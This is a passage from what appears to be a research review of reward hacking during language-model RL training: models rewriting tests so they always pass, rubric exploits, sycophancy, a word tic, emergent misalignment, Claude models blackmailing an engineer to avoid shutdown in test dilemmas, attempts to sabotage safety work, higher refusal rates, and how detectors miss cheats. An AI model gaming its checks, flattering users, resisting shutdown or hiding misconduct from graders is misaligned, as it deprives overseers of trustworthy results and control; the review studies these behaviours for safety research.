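Wu and Tang also trained models for 200 steps without write access, then gave them access for the first time and tested them on new problems. Phi cheated on 2.5 percent of the problems and Llama on 1.9 percent. The earlier training had not made cheating common, but it could have made a rare, effective cheat somewhat more frequent, and that small increase might be enough for later training to reinforce it.

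To test this, researchers could train two copies of the step-10 checkpoint for another 15 steps without write access. One copy would receive correct rewards. The other would have its rewards shuffled among its answers, so that it trains just as long but learns nothing about what passes. Researchers would then restore access and, before any further update, count the rewrites that always pass. With 10,000 answers from each copy, the difference between one and three such rewrites per thousand would be clear. If only the copy with correct rewards produced more of them, the suggestion would have good support.

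Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, provide a more mathematical test. They sort answers into correct ones, accepted cheats and rejected ones. For each group there is a direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the group more likely, namely the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. Call these directions c for correct answers, h for cheats and r for rejected answers. The share q of cheats among accepted answers grows if

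(h − c) · (c − r) + q × |h − c|² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours cheats over correct ones. The second term can't be negative, and it grows as cheats become more common.

Suppose that leakage is −0.3 and |h − c|² is 4. If 5 percent of accepted answers are cheats, the sum is −0.3 + 0.05 × 4 = −0.1, and the share of cheats falls. At 10 percent the sum is +0.1, and the share grows. The tipping point is 7.5 percent, where the sum is zero. A lucky run of cheats could push the share past that point even though honest learning works against cheating. The tipping point would also move during training, because the directions change.

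Measuring leakage between steps 10 and 25 would show how honest learning affected cheating. A positive value would mean that honest learning promoted cheats even more than correct answers, which would support a strong form of Wu and Tang's suggestion. A weaker form requires only that an update based on honest successes alone would make the always-passing rewrite more likely. The theory assumes exact gradients and scoring that accepts every correct answer. The second assumption can fail in the first phase because a wrong check may reject a correct solution.

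### The "shortcut" direction

Wu and Tang also looked inside the models for a signal that accompanies cheating. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one pair, the first sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closed tickets, and the second describes fixing the underlying problem. They fed 60 of the pairs to a model and recorded its hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes as it reads. The average difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of sentence is the "shortcut" direction. An answer's shortcut score measures how far the model's hidden state for that answer points in this direction.

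The direction correctly separated all 20 of the remaining pairs. Reinforcement learning hardly altered it, as directions taken from the trained models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, where 1 means identical. The score stayed level when the models trained without write access, but rose along with the rate of cheating when they had it. Answers in which the model cheated scored clearly higher than other answers, correct or incorrect.

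Directions made in the same way for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed the cheating less closely than the shortcut direction did. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent cheating mostly as an opportunistic shortcut, not as deliberate deception. That conclusion depends a good deal on whether the directions measure what they are named for. The 20 reserved pairs came from the same collection as the other 60, so they don't establish that the shortcut direction measures shortcuts in code. It may respond in part to something simpler, such as how little work an answer contains.

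The score could help show whether the rewrites in the first phase were a form of cheating or a harmless habit. If they score as high as the later rewrites, they probably had more in common with cheating than with ordinary testing. If they score like honest answers, that would support the view that they were a harmless habit.

Wu and Tang used the shortcut score mainly to reduce cheating. Before calculating advantages, they lowered the reward of answers that scored above their group's average. The better version of this penalty cut cheating from 99.9 to 24.9 percent in Phi and from 78.9 to 15.1 percent in Llama. Phi's honest success rate on new LeetCode problems rose from 1.2 to 12 percent, close to the 15.2 percent it reached when trained without write access. Wu and Tang write that they take the score from the last word of the prompt, but presumably they mean the last word of the answer,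 since using the prompt would give all answers to one problem the same score and make the penalty zero.

### How far the result carries

Wu and Tang observed the three phases in two small models, with one kind of task and one way of cheating, and they deliberately left the tests open to tampering. They don't settle whether larger models or other forms of tampering would show the same pattern. They also trained two newer models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which ended up cheating on 79 and 75 percent of problems. But they report only these final rates, so it is unclear whether cheating retreated during training.

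Because the scarcity of honest reward matters, the result also depends on how hard the problems are for a particular model. A much stronger model would solve most LeetCode problems, so its honest reward would be scarce only on harder tasks. It might also find the effective cheat immediately, with no early phase of failed cheating to abandon.

### Other runs mostly show a rise

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models could also cheat by editing the test or the problem. Only two of the eight models learned to cheat when the researchers trained them directly. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2 percent of which involved cheating. Several of these models then went from almost no cheating to frequent cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

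Cheating rose sharply in some models when their honest performance stopped improving, which fits the scarcity explanation. Other models stopped producing correct solutions that were already earning reward, as we would expect if cheating earns reward more reliably than an imperfect honest method. The curves show cheating rising without a three-phase pattern, but Khalifa and colleagues smoothed them, which could hide a dip as short as the one in Wu and Tang's runs.

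In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same task with a reward that changed over time. A second model learned to tell the first model's answers from example solutions, and an answer received a higher reward if it looked like an example. Cheating rose at around step 30 and quickly dropped back to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues think the second model learned to recognise the cheats once they became common, so cheating was no longer rewarded. They report no later return. In Wu and Tang's runs, cheating fell without such a change in the reward.

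In rubric-based training, another language model judges each answer against a list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which this judging has a known flaw. An answer earns a bonus of 0.5 if it has a particular feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of four such features on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical questions. The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of the eight runs.

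Onset here means the first step at which the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of top-scoring answers with the rewarded feature both reach their thresholds. The reported onset is the most frequent result across 12 pairs of thresholds. In the format run, onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds, while in the two medical runs that cheated earliest, it varied by at most 11 steps.

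| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Reassuring tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means that it was more common in bad answers. Features that often accompanied good answers generally took off sooner, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good answers. This resembles Wu and Tang's idea that honest learning can promote cheating, though in CHERRL this might happen only because the features and good answers occur together. The comparison also relies on only six runs.

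Within 100 steps of onset, the feature became at least 40 percent more common in every run except the one with a fixed format. Wang and colleagues report no later decline, but their measure of onset records when cheating first takes hold, so a decline would not change it.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the parameters of checkpoints instead of their behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. At steps 20 and 80, they subtracted the starting weights from the current ones and found the main direction of the change. The average similarity between the two directions was around 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a run with cheating, where the similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers.

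Cheating thus coincided with a larger turn in the direction of learning. The preliminary study doesn't establish that the turn is specific to cheating, since a switch between two honest strategies might also produce one. It also can't detect a temporary retreat from cheating between the two checkpoints it compares. In the cheating run, the reward rose to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, while performance without the loophole eventually fell to zero.

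The same comparison would be more revealing on Wu and Tang's models. One could calculate the weight change separately for steps 0 to 10, 10 to 25 and 25 to 100. If the third change largely reversed the second, the models would seem to have undone what they learned during the retreat. If it continued in the same direction, it would seem more likely that honest practice prepared the models to cheat.

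## Does a behaviour go away when its reward is withdrawn?

Wu and Tang's models stopped cheating for a while although the reward stayed the same. Usually, though, developers find an unwanted behaviour, trace it to something they rewarded, and stop rewarding it. Published cases suggest that this may not eliminate the behaviour, but none isolates the effect of withdrawing the reward, because the companies changed several things at once or replaced the model.

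The flag game with two strategies shows why a behaviour might persist. Suppose the designers give a bonus for defending until the policy defends in 99 percent of games, and then cancel it. If attack and defence now earn the same, the gap D is zero, so dp/dt is zero too, and training no longer changes how often the policy defends. If defence now earns 0.01 points less than attack, the plain gradient needs about 5,400 units of time to reduce defence to 50 percent of games, or 540,000 updates at a step size of 0.01. A KL penalty would speed this up, but only if the starting model didn't already tend to defend.

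### Goblins in ChatGPT

Overusing a favourite word barely lowers a language model's reward, so one would expect the habit to linger. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so both words may still have been rare.

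The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and most of it came from "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality that instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned the word about 78 times as often as other responses did.

The instruction to be playful explains part of this. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, answers with either word tended to score higher on the reward for the Nerdy style. This is good evidence that training favoured such answers, but weaker evidence that the words themselves raised the score, since an answer that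 mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answer and scoring it again would show whether the word itself made a difference.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but creature words became more common without the instruction by nearly the same proportion as with it. This could happen because the model uses shared parameters in both situations. As a hypothetical example, suppose a word's rate is 1 percent with the instruction and 0.01 percent without it. If training raises the word's logit by 2.3 in both situations, its odds become about ten times higher, and the rates rise to about 9 percent and 0.1 percent.

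### How the habit got into the training data

Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the examples. In the feedback loop OpenAI describes, the reward made the tic more common in rollouts, some rollouts became fine-tuning examples, and those examples made the model still more likely to produce the tic. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

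A simple model shows how such a loop can keep a habit alive after its reward has gone. Let a be the share of fine-tuning examples that come from the previous model, and assume that the other examples never contain the word. Let s be the factor by which the reward increases the word's frequency in the previous model's answers. If each new model uses the word as often as its examples do, then

next rate = a × s × current rate.

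With a = 0.5 and s = 3, a rate of 1 percent grows to 1.5 percent in the next model and 2.25 percent in the one after. If the developers then withdraw the reward, s falls to 1 and the rate halves with each new model, to 1.1, 0.6 and 0.3 percent. If all the examples came from earlier models (a = 1), the rate would stay at 2.25 percent indefinitely. Filtering the word out of the examples would end the habit in the next model.

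*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tests the effect of old data in small networks. The networks first learned rules of conduct from humans, then trained in an environment that rewarded only completing the task. Without replay of the earlier data, the probability that they broke the rules rose from below 0.7 percent to 99.9 percent within 500 generations of training. With full replay, it stayed at or below 0.01 percent. Replay can also preserve bad conduct. A network that trained on the task first, and then with humans and full replay, still broke the rules about 10 percent of the time after 20,000 generations with humans.

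### After the Nerdy personality

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. The drop could have happened because the personality was no longer in use, even if the model would still behave the same way with it. If the model mentioned the creatures to former Nerdy users only as often as to everyone else, total mentions would fall by about two thirds without any further training.

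GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even with Nerdy responses excluded. The rate in ChatGPT therefore fell and rose again, but across two models, not within one training run. OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The old reward may therefore have influenced GPT-5.5 along with the fine-tuning examples, and OpenAI doesn't separate their effects. The habit continued after the personality was gone, but to find out whether it also continues without the reward, we would need the rate in a model trained entirely after the reward was removed, which OpenAI doesn't give.

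After employees noticed GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins while testing it in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The instruction, reprinted in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who prefer to keep the creatures. An instruction like this can suppress a habit while the instruction is in the prompt, but it does not change the model's parameters.

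### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, another ChatGPT model, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI calls sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check.

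OpenAI gives no weights, but an invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 1, flattery earns more once feedback has a weight above 0.5. A single change that adds 0.2 to the weight on feedback leaves the honest answer ahead, but three such changes raise the weight from 0 to 0.6, and the flattering answer then earns more. This happens even though the weight on the primary signal stays at 1, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

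The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but these included no specific test for sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. Such trials measure, among other things, how often users click thumbs-up, which is much the same signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up by flattery would therefore do well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively.

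OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The rollback solved the immediate problem, but it doesn't show what happens to flattery when its reward is withdrawn, because OpenAI replaced the flattering model instead of training it further. OpenAI could test this by continuing to train that model without the ratings signal and measuring flattery at each checkpoint.

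### Safety training after a model has learned to cheat

Developers can also stop rewarding the old behaviour and train the model towards good conduct instead. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study involving training methods that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses in production. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues), which OpenAI published in June 2026, summarises the design. The models first learned facts about reward hacks from text, then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose scoring they could exploit. They reliably learned to exploit it, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when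 a model trained on a narrow kind of misconduct starts to misbehave much more widely.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained a model further with rewards based on human preferences. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model still misbehaved afterwards, but only in some contexts.

Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the pattern with supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions too. Then they trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Afterwards the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When a system prompt asked it to write its answers as a Python string, as in a coding task, 0.41 percent were misaligned, or about ten in 2,400 (100 answers to each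 question from each of three training runs). The original GPT-4o gave none. The conversations had removed most, but not all, of the misconduct in the coding format.

The difference between contexts was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of examples in a single training run. With 20 percent insecure code in the mix, 22.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned under the coding prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4 percent even with 90 percent insecure code, so anyone who tested such a model only with ordinary questions would think it harmless.

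Another remedy is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, so that it doesn't take the behaviour as a sign of how it should act in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this greatly reduced emergent misalignment in their reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, under a prompt that asked for them. When tested with the same prompt, the model also gave misaligned answers to other questions, at a rate of 21.6 percent if the training examples came from another model and 11.6 percent if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. When the test prompt was only similar or had the opposite meaning, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. Because training on a model's own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, inoculation prompting may work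 better there than in ordinary fine-tuning, though these experiments were supervised.

### Fixing one test or many

Anthropic found a similar gap between contexts in its own models. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that rewards were not the main cause. Nearly all of the safety training was chat, while the dilemmas required the model to act on its own with tools. Where safety training gave it no guidance, the model probably fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from its original training text.

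The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas closely resembling the test, each paired with an answer in which it behaved well. The average rate of misconduct on three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of examples lowered it to about 1 percent. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misconduct on held-out measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had undergone such training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Penalising the visible signs of a behaviour can also teach a model to hide the behaviour rather than stop it.

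In another set of training examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself had no opportunity to misbehave. With 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations, the model improved as much on the dilemma tests as it did with 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests, and it did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The researchers think learning the reasons for good conduct carries over to new situations better than learning the right action for each situation.

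Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the improvement from such documents persisted through further reinforcement learning. But the researchers chose training tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so the later rewards reinforced what the model had learned from the documents. A harder test would use rewards that don't depend on harmlessness, or that favour cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that encourage it.

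### Training for beneficial traits

OpenAI's June 2026 study comes closest to showing that a reward can change behaviour broadly. Jagadeesh and colleagues created a dataset of realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 fields from health to law. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a manager wants to install a risky software update on hundreds of warehouse robots just before a VIP visit, and a good answer proposes a small, reversible trial.

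These conversations made up 5 percent of the reinforcement-learning data for one model, the trait model, and standard tasks made up the rest. A baseline model started from the same point and trained for as long on standard tasks alone. On new conversations of the same type, the trait model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The trait model also did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety, honesty and usefulness, and its average lead across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, but the trait model did significantly worse on three tests.

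The improvement extended to other fields. A model whose extra conversations were all about health scored higher than the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On one test with impossible coding tasks, where cheating is the only way to pass, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

The researchers then tested whether the conversations or the reward had caused the improvement. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, which isolates the effect of the reward more directly than most experiments do. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven.

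A model can also look safer by refusing more often. The trait model refused 23.9 percent of the time on the safety tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline, and 2.7 percent of the time in everyday chats, compared with 1.5 percent. But in cases where both models answered, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals account for at most part of the change.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested in two ways whether the traits persist under pressure. In one, a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models improved by about the same amount when the prompt asked for careful advice, so the trait model hadn't simply stopped responding to instructions.

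The other was fine-tuning on inaccurate or dangerous medical advice. The table gives the loss on each test:

| Test | Model before any reinforcement learning | Trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, a test of medical answers | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model conduct | 0.27 | 0.16 |

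The trait model still learned to give bad medical advice, but its other conduct changed much less than the other model's. Jagadeesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the other model had not undergone any reinforcement learning, and a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might offer the same protection. Running the same fine-tuning on the baseline trained on standard tasks would show how much of the protection comes from the traits.

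### How widely each change worked

The companies' interventions differ in how far their effects reached beyond the situations they targeted:

| Intervention | Where it worked | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | Creature words fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking | They rose again in GPT-5.5, which had no such personality |
| Harmless conversations after insecure code | Misconduct almost vanished on ordinary questions | It also fell in the coding format, but a little remained |
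| Training on near-copies of a dilemma test | Misconduct fell on that test | Held-out measures did not improve |
| Training to advise users on ethical dilemmas | Misconduct fell on the dilemma tests | A broader assessment also improved |
| Rewarding beneficial traits | Trait scores rose on new conversations | 44 of 53 other tests improved and three became significantly worse |

No intervention was shown to reduce misconduct in every situation. Only the rollback of GPT-4o should have removed the update's effects in every situation, because it restored the earlier model. Among the methods that continued training a model, teaching general reasons or rewarding traits across many fields had the widest effects. Adding good examples or removing one source of a habit left more of the unwanted behaviour in place.

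Researchers could easily extend the OpenAI study to test withdrawal directly. They would continue training the finished trait model, replacing its 5 percent of trait conversations with standard tasks, and measure the traits at regular checkpoints. If a trait has no effect on reward in the standard tasks, it should persist for a long time, as defence does in the flag game when the bonus disappears. A trait that reduces reward should fade faster. Admitting uncertainty, for instance, may lower a model's score on tasks that reward confident answers.

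## How are behaviours counted across training, and how do the counts mislead?

Researchers tracking behaviours across training need to count each one reliably at every checkpoint. The count depends on a detector, which classifies each rollout as containing the behaviour or not, and on how many rollouts it examines. Detector errors or too few rollouts can make a behaviour seem to fade or return when the policy hasn't changed.

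### Six kinds of detector

| Detector | What it needs | What it misses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged events | A game or program that records what happens | The purpose of an action | Compare the log with replays |
| Hand-written rule | An exact description of the behaviour | Variants its author didn't foresee | Read flagged and unflagged rollouts |
| Trained classifier | Hundreds of labelled examples | Behaviours missing from the examples | Test it on labelled examples it hasn't seen |
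| Unsupervised clusters | Many recordings and a choice of features | Differences the features leave out | Have people label segments without seeing the clusters |
| Language model as grader | A written definition | Anything the transcript doesn't show | Compare its verdicts with human ones |
| Probe of internal activity | Access to the network and contrasting examples | Information stored in a form the probe can't read | Compare it with probes for unrelated concepts |

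Logs give exact counts of events, but they don't always show what behaviour led to them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded every action, the state of the game and the activity of the network, so they could report that their expert foragers ate about once every 95 steps. But a log of meals doesn't show whether an agent returned to a food patch it remembered or found one by chance. To study that, the researchers needed a rule of their own, which treated the moment 50 steps before a meal as the point when the agent made its choice.

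A rule for detecting a behaviour can flag runs that don't show it and miss runs that do. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems with test files that the agents could edit, and compared several detectors with human review. One rule flagged every change to the test files. It caught a run in which Google's Gemini edited the test script, but also at least five in which Gemini deleted the script after passing all the tests, apparently to tidy up. The researchers count only the edit as reward hacking. The rule also can't detect an agent that writes the expected answers into its own solution, which happened more often.

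Hidden tests are another kind of rule. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were rough heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Some hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so a search limited to solutions that passed those tests would have missed them.

Broad categories are easier to detect than narrow ones. The water-maze classifier, which was trained on 100 to 200 hand-labelled paths per strategy, was about 80 percent accurate overall but over 90 percent accurate at separating navigation by landmarks from circling and getting stuck. Narrow categories are harder to detect partly because one path can fit two of them. An agent that guesses the right corner on its first try takes the same path as one that knew where the platform was.

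Jaderberg and colleagues produced the Capture the Flag clusters without labels, but they don't report checking them against human judgement. So we don't know how often a viewer would describe a segment from the "defence" cluster as defence.

Language models can grade behaviour that is hard to capture in a rule. In the *EvilGenie* tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1 percent of clean runs and missed 2 of 12 reward hacks (16.7 percent), though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from 2 to 48 percent. Gabor and colleagues also didn't read every unflagged run, so there may be other hacks that all their detectors missed. *EvilGenie* cites a study of GPT-5 by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which found the same miss rate but a higher false-alarm rate of 4.6 percent.

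Agreement between two model graders is weaker evidence than agreement with people. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as graders, and they agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. On 25 cases with human labels, most of them chosen for their difficulty, each grader matched the human label only 19 times. The graders agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, and their shared answer matched the human label in 18.

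Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

On one of the tasks, the graders agreed on 86.4 percent of runs, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52. These figures imply that the graders would have agreed on about 72 percent of runs by chance, which is most of the agreement observed.

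Probes use the network's internal activity instead of its output. In the Capture the Flag study, Jaderberg and colleagues used probes to predict the answers to 200 yes-or-no questions about the game. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing would give an AUC of 50 percent. On whether both flags were lying loose, the AUC was 91 percent for the main agent and 70 percent for the self-play agent.

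A probe can have a high AUC and still measure something other than what its name suggests. To check the shortcut direction, Wu and Tang made similar directions for wordiness, formality and code style. The shortcut direction separated cheating from other answers with an AUC of 97 percent, while the other three reached 51 to 57 percent. Length or style alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

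### How detector errors change the count

If a detector has a false-alarm rate f and a miss rate m, then

measured rate = true rate × (1 − m) + (1 − true rate) × f.

With the two pairs of error rates above, this gives:

| True rate | Measured with f = 1%, m = 16.7% | Measured with f = 4.6%, m = 16.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Because of false alarms, a behaviour that has vanished will still seem to occur in 1 to 5 percent of rollouts. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, about 12 out of 13 flags from the better detector are false, so someone has to read the flagged rollouts.

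For common behaviours, one can solve the equation for the true rate if the detector's error rates stay the same throughout training, but they may change. Suppose a model cheats in 20 percent of rollouts at every checkpoint but gradually switches to a new kind of cheat, which the detector misses 80 percent of the time. The measured rate falls from 17.5 to 4.8 percent, although the true rate hasn't changed. Similarly, if a detector had flagged only rewritten tests that contained real checks, Wu and Tang's models would have seemed to stop cheating just as their cheating began to work.

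A detector given a general instruction may catch more variants of cheating than one given a list of known tricks. Wu and Tang asked Claude 4.5 Haiku only whether an answer appeared to exploit the evaluator, without mentioning rewritten tests. Lowering the reward for flagged answers cut Phi's final cheating rate from 99.9 to 31.6 percent. But once a detector affects the reward, training favours the cheats it misses, so researchers need a different detector to measure how much cheating is left.

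### How many rollouts it takes

If a behaviour has rate p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, n has to be about 3 ÷ p:

| Behaviour rate | Rollouts needed to see it once, with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The same formula shows that a behaviour missing from a sample may still occur. If it never appears in 1,000 rollouts, its rate could still be about 0.3 percent, because a behaviour that common would be missing from 5 percent of samples that size. At that rate, a million uses under the same conditions would produce about 3,000 cases.

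Measuring a change in how often a behaviour occurs takes more rollouts than seeing it once. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, requires about 430 rollouts at each of the two checkpoints.

All of these figures are calculated as if rollouts were independent, but rollouts on the same problem tend to resemble each other. The usual correction divides the number of rollouts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of rollouts per problem and ρ is the correlation between them. Wu and Tang sampled 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems at every training step. If ρ were 0.3, those 256 rollouts would be equivalent to only about 47 independent ones, and the standard error of a rate near 50 percent would be 7 percentage points instead of 3. For a fixed total number of rollouts, using many problems with a few rollouts each therefore gives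 a more precise estimate.

### Comparing whole profiles

A behaviour profile lists the rates of all the behaviours at one checkpoint. To compare profiles from Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues used the Hellinger distance. For two profiles with rates pᵢ and qᵢ, each adding up to 1, it is

H = √(½ × Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²).

The Hellinger distance between two behaviour profiles is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no behaviour in common. Suppose an agent spends 30 percent of its time camping, 10 percent defending and 60 percent on everything else, and later spends 5, 30 and 65 percent on them. The squared differences between the square roots of these proportions are 0.105, 0.054 and 0.001. Half their sum is 0.080, and the square root of that is the distance, 0.28.

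The square roots give rare behaviours a large influence. A rise from 0 to 1 percent adds about 120 times as much to the sum as a rise from 30 to 31 percent. This helps reveal a new behaviour early but also amplifies sampling noise. With 32 behaviours, two samples of 1,000 independent segments each from the same policy would typically be about 0.09 apart. Any distance between checkpoints should be compared with this baseline.

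The distance can also help find revivals. If the profile at step 400 is closer to the one at step 100 than to the one at step 250, the agent has gone back to something like its earlier play. Identifying which behaviour returned still requires the individual rates.

### A rise and fall that depends on the grader

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) illustrates several of these problems. The researchers tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from throughout its later training. The model first learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers. The 76 test prompts gave the model opportunities to evade shutdown, deceive people or otherwise seek power. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to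 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as such behaviour. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers as a check.

| Checkpoint | Flagged by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average score | Answers on which the two graders agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 0.303 | 75.0% |
| After preference pairs | 38.2% | 0.387 | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 0.420 | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 0.287 | 77.6% |
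| Final model | 11.8% | 0.224 | 88.2% |

Someone who tested only the first and last checkpoints would see a decline and miss the rise. But most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. From the start of reinforcement learning to step 200, the number of flagged answers rose only from 29 to 35, and at the other checkpoints up to step 450 it was between 26 and 31. The peak at step 200 may therefore be partly due to chance.

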